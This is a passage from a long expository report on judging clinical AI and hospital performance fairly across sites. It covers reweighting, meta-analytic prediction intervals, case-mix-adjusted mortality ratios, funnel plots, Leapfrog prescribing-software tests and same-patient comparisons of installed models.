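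Reweighting works only if each kind of patient at the target hospital also appears at the hospital under study. If the hospital under study has no transplant patients, no weighting can correct for their absence. The weights also have to capture the real differences between the groups. In simulations, de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues obtained unbiased AUROCs only when the two populations overlapped and the membership model allowed for curved relationships as well as straight ones. Even then, weighting reduces the effective sample size. Hospital B's 1,000 patients carry about as much information after weighting as 308 unweighted ones, because a few patients receive very large weights.

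Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, applied reweighting to data from 10,693 patients who received a new heart valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. For each hospital in turn, they trained a model to predict 30-day mortality on the other four and tested it on that hospital. At four of the five, the model did worse than on held-out patients from the training hospitals. Reweighting the test patients to match those at the training hospitals reduced or removed the gap at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, but a marked gap remained at Hospital 5.

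Doctors at Hospital 5 also inserted the valve through the groin less often, in 56% of patients compared with 80% to 95% at the other hospitals. The route was one of the model's inputs. It depends partly on a patient's arteries but probably also on local habit, so reweighting on such an input treats variation in medical practice as though it were variation in patients.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise ordinary membership models for relying on whatever best separates two datasets, which need not be what makes a patient unusual. In their simulation, such a model sometimes rated patients as more typical the further they were from the original data. They instead used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's record and then reconstructs it. They trained the network on the original patients, so a poor reconstruction indicates that a patient is unlike them. Developers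 can share the trained network with every hospital while keeping the original records private.

Errors were much larger among unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because the study measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. Even a prediction that matches a patient's true risk, p, has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.03 for a patient with a 3% risk of death and 0.09 for one with a 10% risk. If the unfamiliar patients were sicker, their scores would have been worse even if every prediction had matched the true risk.

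### Meta-analysis and the next hospital

The methods so far compare hospitals one at a time. Random-effects meta-analysis combines results from many hospitals to estimate how much performance varies between them, and it can suggest what to expect at a hospital that hasn't yet tested the model. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes pairs of patients from the same hospital from pairs in different hospitals. Only same-hospital pairs show how well a model ranks the patients that a hospital's staff must choose between, so an analyst should calculate each hospital's AUROC separately and then combine them.

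*Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review of fertility models, sets out current practice. Its first step is to convert each AUROC to the logit scale, where the values come closer to a bell curve:

θᵢ = ln[AUROCᵢ / (1 − AUROCᵢ)]

The standard error of θᵢ is the width of its 95% confidence interval on this scale divided by 3.92. The analyst then estimates the average μ and the variance τ² of the hospitals' true values. With k hospitals, the 95% prediction interval for a new one is:

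μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of μ, and t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. Finally, the analyst converts both ends of the interval back to AUROCs.

Patel and colleagues combined 11 results for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.70. That interval describes only the average. Applying the formula to the 11 results gives a prediction interval for a new hospital from about 0.49 to 0.78, so the model might be useless or fairly good there. For version 2, the four AUROCs in Wong's study average about 0.88, but the prediction interval runs from 0.49 to 0.98 because four hospitals are too few to predict performance at a fifth with much precision.

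Patel and colleagues also report an I² of 99.7% for version 1. I² is the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. Like the chi-squared statistic in the Spanish surgery data, it rises with the size of the studies. The prediction interval is more useful to a hospital because it is in the same units as the AUROC.

The interval assumes that the new hospital comes from the same population as the hospitals already studied. Version 1's results come from a single network of nine hospitals and two overlapping studies at Michigan, which are not a random sample of American hospitals. The interval also does not explain why performance varies.

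The same method works for calibration, and the results can be even less certain. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, there were 65 deaths for every 100 predicted. The prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital could expect anything from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many.

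### Why no validation is final

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a prediction model once and for all. Patients and measurements differ between places, and both change over time, so a good result describes one setting in one period. They object to the habit of calling a model valid because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8 in one setting.

A model's AUROC can stay steady while its predicted risks drift further from actual outcomes. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. Among 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths therefore halved, from 0.73 to 0.37, although the AUROC showed no steady decline. Surgeons had begun to accept riskier patients, and care had improved. A hospital that still used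 the old predictions as its benchmark would have looked very safe, a problem that also arises in disputes over hospital mortality rankings.

A successful model can lower its own measured accuracy. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never develops the condition, the alert counts as a false alarm. More effective treatment therefore makes the model appear less accurate.

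Van Calster and colleagues advise testing a model locally before using it, monitoring it afterwards and updating it when necessary. They cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. With a sepsis rate of 2%, that means 5,000 to 10,000 encounters. MetroHealth, with over 100,000 encounters in about a year, could collect them within weeks, but a small rural hospital might need years, by which time its patients or software could have changed. Such hospitals will probably have to rely on evidence from other hospitals, and the prediction intervals above show how uncertain that evidence can be.

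### Whether the model changed and whether it serves the patients

Case-mix adjustment helps to show whether a model works as well as expected given a hospital's patients. The hospital also needs to know whether the model works well enough for those patients, and adjustment can hide the answer. At Hospital B, the observed AUROC of 0.58 is exactly what the model's predictions imply, so an adjusted comparison would show no problem. Yet at a threshold of 30%, the model misses 165 of the 200 patients who develop sepsis.

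The two answers differed in real data from the Dutch heart-valve study. After reweighting, the model tested at Hospital 4 performed about as well as it had on patients from the other hospitals, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues concluded that those hospitals could use it if they withheld predictions for highly unusual patients. But they recommended adapting the model for Hospital 4, where a substantial share of patients were highly unusual and would have had their predictions withheld.

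The answers also call for different remedies. If a sepsis model's observed AUROC is well below the expected one, the hospital should look for a fault, such as a wrongly mapped field, a change in the outcome label or unsuitable local training. If the two agree but both are low, there may be nothing to repair. The hospital might need a model with more informative inputs, a different threshold for some wards, or no sepsis alerts at all. To choose among these options, it has to look at the unadjusted figures, because they describe the patients its staff treat.

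## Tests of whether case-mix adjustment makes hospitals comparable

Case-mix adjustment has caused the most argument when applied to hospital death rates. Brian Jarman of Imperial College London and his colleagues first calculated adjusted rates for English hospitals in 1999, and national league tables have appeared every year since 2001. Critics have shown that adjustment can make equal hospitals look different, because it relies on the hospitals' own records. Comparisons of clinical AI would rely on much the same records.

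### How adjustment can create a difference

A hospital's standardised mortality ratio (SMR) is its number of deaths divided by the expected number, multiplied by 100. Analysts calculate the expected number by fitting a model to national records and adding up the risks of death it predicts for the hospital's patients. A hospital with 120 deaths and 100 expected deaths has an SMR of 120.

Suppose three hospitals each treat 1,000 patients. At each, 300 are sick, of whom 20% die, and 700 are fairly well, of whom 5% die, so each hospital has 60 + 35 = 95 deaths. Hospital A records every patient correctly, Hospital B records only 150 of its sick patients as sick, and Hospital C records all 300 of its sick patients and 200 of its well ones as sick.

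| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients recorded as sick | 300 | 150 | 500 |
| Expected deaths | 95 | 72.5 | 125 |
| Observed deaths | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| SMR | 100 | 131 | 76 |
| Death rate among those recorded as sick | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Death rate among those recorded as well | 5% | 7.6% | 5% |

For Hospital B, the expected number of deaths is 150 × 20% + 850 × 5%, or 72.5. The unadjusted death rate of 9.5% at every hospital is correct, and adjustment introduces an error.

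The health researcher Jon Nicholl named this mistake the constant risk fallacy. It is the assumption that a risk factor carries the same risk everywhere. In the example, patients recorded as "sick" have a 20% risk of death at Hospital A but only 14% at Hospital C. If all three hospitals had missed half their sick patients, their SMRs would still have been equal.

### Four English hospitals

*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) looked for the fallacy in about 286,000 admissions to four hospitals in the West Midlands. In the first year of data, the hospitals' SMRs ranged from 88 to 143. The model behind these figures came from the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College and adjusted for factors including age, sex, deprivation, main diagnosis, emergency admission and the Charlson index, which scores a patient's other illnesses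 from 0 to 6.

The test took the national model's prediction for each patient and checked whether any risk factor still made a difference at a particular hospital:

logit(risk of death) = logit(pᵢ) + aₕ + bₕ × xᵢ

Here pᵢ is the risk the national model predicts for patient i, and aₕ allows hospital h to have higher or lower mortality overall. The factor being tested is xᵢ, for example the Charlson index. If that factor carries the same risk at hospital h as nationally, bₕ is zero.

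Sex and deprivation passed the test, and age very nearly did. The Charlson comorbidity index failed because, depending on the hospital and year, each extra point was associated with odds of death from 8% lower to 7% higher than the national model predicted. Emergency admission failed by much more, with odds of death 38% to 355% higher than predicted.

A nonzero bₕ could mean that the adjustment is biased, or that the hospital treats its sickest patients badly, in which case its SMR should rise. No statistical test can separate the two explanations, so Mohammed and colleagues looked for other evidence. The hospital with the lowest SMR had the highest average Charlson index, 1.54, while the others averaged about 1 or less. Yet its emergency admissions, lengths of stay and crude death rate didn't suggest that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals began to record more diagnoses per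 patient, the index's effect differed less between them. Both findings suggest that the index partly measured how thoroughly each hospital coded.

Emergency admission had a different problem, because hospitals differed in whom they admitted. Some admitted people with minor complaints for a few hours, which helps them meet waiting-time targets. Depending on the hospital, between 10.4% and 20.4% of emergency admissions ended the same day, and those patients died less than half as often as other emergency patients (46 per 1,000 compared with 107). This probably explains only a little of the gap between SMRs of 88 and 143, because at those death rates, raising the same-day share from 10.4% to 20.4% would lower the average emergency death rate only from about 101 to 95 per 1,000.

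Mohammed and colleagues concluded that it was "less than credible" to read the SMRs as differences in quality. That conclusion goes somewhat further than their evidence. They showed that two of the adjusters were unsafe at four hospitals, but they did not recalculate the SMRs without those adjusters.

### How much the errors matter

In a reply from the Dr Foster Unit, *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) accepted that poor coding affects SMRs but argued that the size of the effect matters most. They objected that a made-up example, in which under-recording alone doubled a hospital's SMR to 202, was extreme.

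In *Hospital standardized mortality ratios*, Jarman, Aylin and Bottle later recalculated English SMRs in several ways, for example without adjusting for comorbidity or without counting emergency patients who went home alive the same day. The new SMRs correlated with the originals at above 0.8, but differences of up to 10 points were common, and a significant minority of hospitals crossed the limits for flagging outliers. The choice of adjusters therefore makes little difference to the general pattern, but it can decide whether a particular hospital is investigated.

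Mid Staffordshire, one of the four West Midlands hospitals, had an SMR of 127 in 2005–06. According to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*, a national guide in 2009 listed it among the five most improved hospitals, at about the time the regulator was calling it "appalling". The early figure rightly pointed to a problem, but the later improvement may be partly due to coding, since the hospital had started to record more diagnoses.

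Even with perfect records, it would be hard to judge hospitals' care by their adjusted death rates, because good care can't prevent most hospital deaths. Girling and colleagues (2012), in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, modelled how well a high standardised mortality ratio (SMR) identifies hospitals with many preventable deaths. They estimated that if 6% of deaths are preventable, at most 9% of the hospitals with SMRs in the top 2.5% are also among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths.

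Girling and colleagues assumed that hospitals' death rates have a standard deviation of 20, on a scale where the average hospital has 100 deaths, and that case mix explains 80% of the variance. This leaves a variance of 20² × 0.2 = 80. Preventable deaths average 6 per hospital, with an assumed standard deviation of 40% of that average, or 2.4, which gives a variance of 5.8. Preventable deaths therefore account for only about 7% of the variance in SMRs (5.8 / 80).

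The result depends heavily on the 6%. If 15% of deaths were preventable, up to 30% of flags would be correct. The 40% is also a rough guess, because it comes from a study of harmful events in general. But the argument doesn't depend on exact numbers, and it suggests that SMRs should work better where good care could prevent a larger share of deaths, as in planned surgery.

### Recorded illness in American regions

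The same dispute arose over regions in the United States. In *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010) divided the 306 referral regions into five groups by Medicare spending on patients in their last six months of life, a measure of the intensity of care. They followed 51,914 people who moved between regions.

People from the same group of regions had similar numbers of diagnoses before they moved, wherever they were going. Among those who started in the least intensive regions, recorded diagnoses then rose by 101% for people who moved to a more intensive region and by 62% for people who moved within that group. Each step up in intensity added 5.9% to a mover's risk score, which Medicare calculates from diagnoses to adjust payments. By the end, people who had moved to the most intensive regions had scores 19% higher than those who had moved to the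 least intensive. A difference that large would make a region's adjusted death rate look 15% lower.

Death rates in the year after the move were similar whether people went to more or less intensive regions, so sicker people probably hadn't chosen the intensive ones. Song and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra diagnoses were correct, but many may have been, because doctors who order more tests find more disease. Even correct diagnoses would make the adjustment misleading, because equally ill people in other regions had the same diseases without a record of them.

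Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues (2013), in *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment*, tried to correct for this. They measured how closely doctors in each region observe their patients by the average number of doctors' visits in the last six months of life. This average ranged from 10 to 59 and was not correlated with regional death rates, but it was strongly correlated with the number of recorded diagnoses. They predicted each patient's Charlson index from the region's visit rate and kept only the part that visits did not predict. The table gives deaths per 1,000 Medicare patients.

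| | Adjusted for age, sex and race | Also adjusted for recorded illness | Also adjusted for illness corrected for visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth of regions with fewest visits | 51.0 | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Fifth of regions with most visits | 50.0 | 46.4 | 51.5 |
| Minneapolis | 43.4 | 53.6 | 50.6 |
| Miami | 51.6 | 42.2 | 52.2 |

The standard adjustment reversed the order of Minneapolis and Miami. It also increased the overall variation between regions, though adjusting for real differences in illness should normally reduce it.

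Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues, economists who had already studied patients who moved between regions, proposed a second correction in *Adjusting Risk Adjustment* (2017). They estimated that half of the regional variation in measured health came from diagnostic practice, and calculated a correction factor for each region from the change in movers' recorded health around the time of the move. The correction lowered Miami's average risk score by 13% and raised that of St Paul, Minnesota, by 10%. In Texas, patients in McAllen had looked 25% sicker than those in El Paso, and the correction cut the difference to 15%.

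The results from movers also cast some doubt on the correction for visits. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors tend to diagnose more aggressively in regions with sicker people. If so, removing all the variation associated with frequent visits also removes some real differences in illness.

Another option is to avoid doctors' diagnoses altogether. David Wennberg, Sharp and colleagues (2014), in *A population health approach to reducing observational intensity bias*, built an index from rates of hip fracture, stroke, obesity and smoking, and from the number of days people said they had felt physically unwell. They rejected survey questions such as whether a doctor had ever told someone they had diabetes. The index explained 65% of the regional variation in death rates that remained after adjustment for age, sex and race, while Medicare's standard risk score explained 2%. But most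 of the index's data describe whole counties, and a hospital's patients may differ a good deal from the county's population.

None of these corrections has solved the problem, and researchers now often design their studies to avoid it. *Spending Changes After Moving to Areas With Greater ACO Participation*, a study of a Medicare payment programme, left risk scores out of its main analysis because the programme probably affected them. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* compared how heavily private insurance plans coded diagnoses, but only among plans in the same local market, where doctors' habits should be similar.

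England still publishes an official mortality ratio, which depends partly on how an admission is defined. Telstra Health reports that NHS England told hospital trusts to move same-day emergency care out of the inpatient data by July 2025. *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) warns that this may raise a trust's ratio. Patients who go home the same day add to expected deaths but rarely die, so a trust that stops counting them can suddenly look more dangerous. The indicator is published with separate figures on depth of coding and admission method, which help readers spot such effects but do not remove them.

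### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows which hospitals differ from the average by more than chance. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* describes how to build one. Each hospital is a dot, with its SMR on the vertical axis and its expected number of deaths on the horizontal axis. Two curves mark the control limits, and a hospital outside them is an outlier. If deaths vary by chance as rare, independent events do, the limits are approximately:

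Limits = 100 × (1 ± z / √E)

E is the expected number of deaths, and z is 1.96 for 95% limits or 3.09 for 99.8% limits. The 95% limits are about 80 and 120 for a hospital with 100 expected deaths, and 96 and 104 for one with 2,500, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

Control limits allow only for chance, so they can't reveal a mistake in the expected number of deaths. In the example of the three hospitals, Hospitals B and C differ only in their record-keeping, but B counts as a bad outlier and C as a good one. Hospital B has 72.5 expected deaths, 95% limits of about 77 and 123, and an SMR of 131. Hospital C has limits of 82 and 118 and an SMR of 76. More patients would make the error look more convincing, because the limits would narrow while the SMRs stayed the same.

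Real hospitals usually vary more than chance alone would produce, partly because no adjustment captures every difference between patients. Statisticians call this overdispersion and measure it with

φ = (1 / k) × Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is observed deaths and k is the number of hospitals. φ should be near 1 if only chance is at work. The simplest correction multiplies the distance between the target and each limit by √φ. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* estimated a φ of 4.39 for 41 hospitals that treated heart attacks and related conditions, which makes the limits about 2.1 times as wide. Several hospitals were outliers before the correction. Afterwards there was one on the bad side and one on the good side.

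The statistician David Spiegelhalter's work for NHS regulators, which REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes, produces a funnel that stops narrowing at large hospitals. One way to get this shape is to add a fixed variance τ² for differences that adjustment has missed:

Limits = 100 × (1 ± z × √(1/E + τ²))

If τ is 0.1, the hospital with 2,500 expected deaths gets 95% limits of 80 and 120 in place of 96 and 104.

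Wider limits prevent many hospitals from being wrongly flagged as outliers, but they treat all the extra variation as harmless. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, warns that real differences can remain among units inside the widened limits. This could matter more for software than for doctors, because one bad update can reach many hospitals at once. The fault would raise φ and widen the limits, which would make the fault itself hard to detect.

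When many hospitals are compared, some will be flagged by chance. If all 731 hospitals that used version 2 of Epic's sepsis model in 2025 had equally good systems, about 37 would fall outside 95% limits, half of them on the bad side. With 99.8% limits, only one or two would. If instead 20 of the 731 had a real fault and the 95% limits caught 16 of them, about 18 sound hospitals would also fall on the bad side, so fewer than half of the hospitals flagged there would have a fault. Stricter limits would avoid flagging most of the sound hospitals but would also miss more of the faulty ones.

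### Adjusted comparisons of AI systems

The studies above concern deaths and diagnoses, so applying any of this to clinical AI is an inference. A group of hospitals could calculate a standardised ratio for missed cases by dividing the number of sepsis cases a system missed by the number it would typically miss among similar patients. A hospital should learn more about its software from this ratio than from an SMR, because few deaths depend on whether an alert went off, while every missed case is at least an error by the system, even if no other copy of it would have caught the case.

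Poor records would distort this ratio too, but they could also cause real misses. Hospitals usually finalise diagnosis codes after patients have left, so a coding error can distort an SMR without having affected anyone's care. An AI system, however, may read the diagnosis list while the patient is still in hospital. If the list omits cancer, the system may underestimate the patient's risk and miss the sepsis. The adjustment would also count the patient as an easy case, which would lower the expected number of misses. The ratio would then rise partly because the system missed a case and partly because the expected number was too low.

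### Alerts that change the outcome label

An AI system can also change the evidence a hospital uses to judge it. In the four-site study of Epic's model, an alert could prompt clinicians to order the culture and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis required, as well as the blood tests that reveal failing organs.

Of the 1,000 patients from the start of the report, the model flags 80 of the 100 who have sepsis and 180 of the 900 who don't. Suppose that when doctors see no alerts, they order enough tests and treatment for 70% of septic patients to meet the definition. When doctors see alerts, 95% of the flagged septic patients meet it. So do 10% of the falsely flagged patients, because their organs are failing for some other reason.

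| | Alerts hidden from staff | Alerts shown to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, septic and meeting the definition | 56 | 76 |
| Flagged, not septic but meeting the definition | 0 | 18 |
| Not flagged, septic and meeting the definition | 14 | 14 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 87% |
| Measured PPV | 22% | 36% |

The model is identical in both columns. Even if the system flagged 260 patients at random, and so caught 26% of true sepsis cases, its measured sensitivity would be about 48% under the same assumptions.

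Successful treatment has the opposite effect, because an alert that prevents a case counts as a false alarm. A hospital can't tell from its own figures which effect is larger. The steady sepsis rates that reassured Wong and colleagues don't rule out either effect, since the rate would also stay level if the alerts prevented about as many recorded cases as they created.

Comparisons between hospitals are least reliable when staff respond differently to alerts. A hospital where doctors act on nearly every alert could seem to have a better model than one where they ignore most of them, even if both run the same software. The cleanest solution is to measure the model's performance while staff cannot see its scores, as Mass General Brigham did. A hospital whose alerts are already live could withhold a small random share of them, if its ethics committee agreed, and compare those patients with the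 rest. It could also ask doctors to review a random sample of records without telling them which patients had alerts. This would only partly fix the problem, because reviewers would still see tests that alerts had prompted.

### Choosing what to adjust for

Mohammed and colleagues suggest testing an adjustment variable by asking whether the same patient would get a different value at another hospital. Age wouldn't change, but a comorbidity score might. For AI, a second test is whether the value was fixed before the system could influence it.

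| Possible adjuster | Same value at another hospital? | Fixed before the system acts? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, deprivation of home address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First vital signs on arrival | Mostly | Yes, if staff take them before the first score | Yes |
| First blood results | Mostly, if staff order the test | Usually | Yes, with a check on who gets tested |
| Diagnoses from before the admission | Depends on local coding | Not if alerts in earlier stays prompted them | Only after testing |
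| Diagnoses coded after discharge | Often not | No | No |
| Number of tests, transfer to intensive care | No | No | No |

*Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* supports the use of early measurements. It describes two identical unconscious stroke patients, one labelled "stroke" and the other "syncope" (fainting). Adjustment by label would treat them as different, but their blood results would be the same whichever hospital tested them. But hospitals differ in whether and how soon they take blood, as the missing blood counts in the four-site Epic study suggest.

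Adjusting for diagnoses made after admission can hide the failure under investigation. If an AI system misses a case of sepsis and the patient's kidneys then fail, the code for kidney failure makes the case look like one that any system might have missed. *Comparison of the performance of the CMS Hierarchical Condition Category* notes that researchers can avoid adjusting for complications of hospital care by using only diagnoses from before the admission. Comparisons of AI should also avoid adjusting for missing data, because adjusting for a missing lactate result would hide the effect of a hospital's failed data connection.

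Hospitals can run the test for bₕ on any adjuster that remains in doubt, using missed cases instead of deaths as the outcome. If strict rules leave only age, sex and deprivation, which are poor measures of how ill someone is, a cancer centre could look bad simply because its patients are harder to assess. It would be sensible to publish the ratio with and without the doubtful adjusters. If a hospital is an outlier in only one version, someone should read a sample of its missed cases before anyone changes the software.

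## Tests that run the same patients through every hospital's system

Case-mix adjustment corrects for differences between hospitals' patients after the fact, using records that may be unreliable. A same-case test needs no such adjustment because it sends the same patient records to every hospital's system and compares the output. If one copy of a sepsis model alerts on 180 of 1,000 records and another alerts on 120 of the same 1,000, differences between patients cannot explain the gap.

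### Where the records enter

The point at which records enter the system determines what a same-case test can detect. Giving each model a finished table of inputs would compare only the models and their thresholds. Entering the patients into each hospital's record system, as staff would, also tests the field mapping and any local processing code. This takes more work, and real records from another hospital must first be translated into local codes. A translation mistake would look like a fault in the receiving hospital's system.

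A model such as Epic's rescores patients throughout a stay, so the tester has to replay each stay in order and give the model each blood result only at the point when the laboratory released it. The test should also exclude patients whose records any of the hospitals used for local fine-tuning, because a model may do unusually well on those patients.

Using the same records also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that in the example above the first copy alone flags 70 records, the second alone flags 10, and they agree on the rest. The difference in alert rates is 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. Two separate samples of 1,000 patients each would give a margin of about 3.1 points.

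### The Leapfrog test of prescribing software

The closest large precedent is a test of the software that checks doctors' drug orders against fixed rules and warns of dangers such as an allergy. The Leapfrog Group, an employer-backed organisation that rates American hospitals, has offered hospitals this test since 2008. Almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A hospital downloads a set of fictitious patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and adds them to its live record system. A clinician enters dangerous drug orders for them and notes any warnings. Almost all the orders come from real incidents in which patients were injured or died. The score is the share of dangerous orders that set off a warning or a block, excluding orders for drugs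 that the hospital's clinicians can't order. Hospitals have six hours to finish, and Leapfrog disqualifies those that report warnings on too many harmless control orders.

Jane Metzger and colleagues published test results from 62 hospitals in 2010. The hospitals' software caught 53% of the orders that would have killed a patient, according to Health Imaging's *HealthAffairs*. The six best hospitals scored between 71% and 82% and the six worst between 10% and 18%, according to Merrill's *Study finds "uneven" effort by hospitals in implementing clinical decision support*. Later studies included far more hospitals. The latest, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* by Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), covers only hospitals that used one commercial drug database, Medi-Span.

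| | Metzger and colleagues | Classen and colleagues | Co and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of testing | 2008 | 2009–2018 | 2017–2019 |
| Hospitals | 62 | 2,314 | 358 |
| Average score, first to last year | – | 53.9% to 65.6% | 61.1% to 68.8% |
| Spread between hospitals | 10% to 82% | Standard deviation of 15.4 points in 2018 | 24% to 100% in 2018 |
| Variation explained by the vendor of the record system | 27% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

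The vendor's share of the variation fell from 27% to 0.1% across the three studies, but these figures are not directly comparable because the studies covered different hospitals and only the last held the drug database constant. The 27% may also be too high, because with 62 hospitals and seven vendors, the vendor would appear to explain about 10% of the variation by chance even if all the systems were equally good. Still, most of the variation in all three studies was not explained by the vendor. Classen and colleagues found that each of the nine leading vendors had at least one hospital with a perfect score.

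Hospitals with the same products scored very differently. Bates, Newark and colleagues (2019), in *Ensuring Safe Performance of Electronic Health Records*, looked at the four most common combinations of record system and drug database in 2018. Within each combination, the best and worst hospitals were between 65 and 86 points apart. Scores also varied widely among hospitals under common ownership. Co and colleagues cite preliminary results from 2024 for two health systems, each of which used one record vendor and one drug database throughout. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% across one system's 17 hospitals and from 26% to 89% across the other's 16.

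Some of this spread is luck, because each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders. An earlier version of the test had 44 orders. If these were drawn independently from a large pool, a hospital whose software would catch 65% of the pool would score between 51% and 79% in about 19 tests out of 20. Luck could easily produce a ten-point gap between two equally good hospitals, but not a range from 26% to 89% among 16 of them.

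### Factory settings and local choices

Co and colleagues also ran one hospital's version of the test on Medi-Span's drug database outside any hospital, with every alert switched on. The database scored 94%, while the hospitals that used it averaged 65.7% that year. The gap was widest for drugs that are risky in old age, where the database caught every dangerous order and the hospitals caught 22%. Hospitals can change which alerts appear, for instance by raising the dose that triggers a warning or hiding warnings about all but the most severe drug interactions. Two of Co's coauthors work for Medi-Span's maker, which has an interest in blaming hospitals' settings for the gap, but the earlier studies also suggest that explanation.

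The hospitals did better than the database in one category, drugs given by the wrong route, scoring 95% against the database's 50%. The database's rules left out some unlikely scenarios. Many hospitals also remove the dangerous option from the ordering screen, so that nobody can order, for example, the cancer drug vincristine as a spinal injection.

The main score doesn't count false alarms, so a score of 94% with every alert on isn't a sensible target. Duke University Hospital scored low on drug interactions and explained why in PSQH's *The Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2010). Its doctors had been overriding about 90% of interaction alerts, so it kept only the most serious ones and left the rest to the pharmacy's system, which the test doesn't cover. Duke's staff estimated that turning all the alerts back on would have raised the score to nearly 100%. Some hospitals may have done this,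 since Bates and colleagues found that hospitals whose software raised more than one needless alert in the test scored about three points higher overall. A low score can therefore reflect a reasonable local decision, and a test of clinical AI would need to report false alarms alongside missed cases.

### What repeated testing changed

Scores rise as hospitals repeat the test, from an average of 55.2% in their first year to 70.3% in their eighth (Holmgren, Co and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the safety of electronic health records*). Only hospitals that kept volunteering reached an eighth year, and they probably cared more about safety to begin with.

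*Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) provides better evidence that the results themselves prompt change. In 2017 Leapfrog publicly gave its top rating to hospitals that scored 50% or more, and a lower rating to those just below. Hospitals at 49% and 51% should be much alike apart from the rating. Over the next year, hospitals just below the line improved by 8.4 points more than those just above it, although the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 16.8. The gain was clear only for simple checks such as allergies and drug interactions, and needless alerts did not noticeably increase. Since hospitals on both sides of the line received their scores, the study measures the effect of a worse public rating, not of testing itself.

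By 2025, 90% of hospitals met Leapfrog's prescribing standard, up from 66% in 2018, according to the Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*. It is less certain that patients are correspondingly safer. Co and colleagues cite a study in which preventable drug injuries were 43% lower for every 5% increase in score. If 5% means five points, a hospital whose score rose by 15 points would avoid about four-fifths of its preventable drug injuries. It is hard to believe that software alone could do this, and hospitals with good software probably do other things well too.

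### Comparable tests of clinical AI

Co and colleagues recommend testing AI for drug orders in the same way at least once a year, and expect the AI to vary between hospitals even more than fixed rules do. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have sent one set of records to several hospitals' working copies of a clinical AI system, though the closest studies each do part of this.

Breast screening already has shared test images in the British PERFORMS scheme, where readers interpret the same sets of mammograms and compare their results with everyone else's. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* describes a study that gave such sets to 552 human readers and one commercial AI system. Running them through every screening service's copy of an AI system would be a small step, though images made elsewhere would not test the service's own X-ray machines.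 *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) describes an evaluation that tested a mammography system on fixed datasets and then monitored it in use. The developer updated the system during the evaluation.

Other researchers have run the same patients through different models. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) compares older and newer models for mammograms, heart tracings and sepsis, and reports that they identified mostly the same patients as high risk. That is mildly reassuring about successive models, but the study did not test differences in hospitals' settings or data connections. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of models that predict antibiotic resistance, shows how easily a comparison can end up using different patients. At one hospital system, the researchers used a median of 18,869 cultures to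 test a model trained only at Stanford, but only 3,729 to test one trained on data from all four sites, because they had to leave out cultures used in training. They warned that this comparison did not match patients, and also ran comparisons on identical cultures.

Simulated patients have so far been used for purposes other than comparing hospitals' systems. *Bridging the Generalisation Gap* (2025) uses artificial data from eight imaginary sites to study how a model's performance falls when the same symptom predicts illness better at some sites than at others. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) tests a small language model that interviews simulated patients, and cautions that hospitals can't simply adopt a threshold set at another site.

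*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the individual installation. It kept the model, the input and the rule for choosing each output the same, changed only the software that runs the model and the arrangement of processors, and found that some predictions changed. Two hospitals could therefore buy the same model, choose the same settings and still get different answers for the same patient. Raising the numerical precision of the most sensitive parts of the model reduced the disagreements.

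### Dividing a gap between instances and patients

Hospitals that exchange records can work out how much of the difference in their alert rates comes from their systems. Suppose hospital A's sepsis model alerts on 18% of its patients and hospital B's on 9%. Each hospital then runs the other's records through its own model.

| | Hospital A's records | Hospital B's records |
|---|---|---|
| Instance A | 18% | 13% |
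| Instance B | 12% | 9% |

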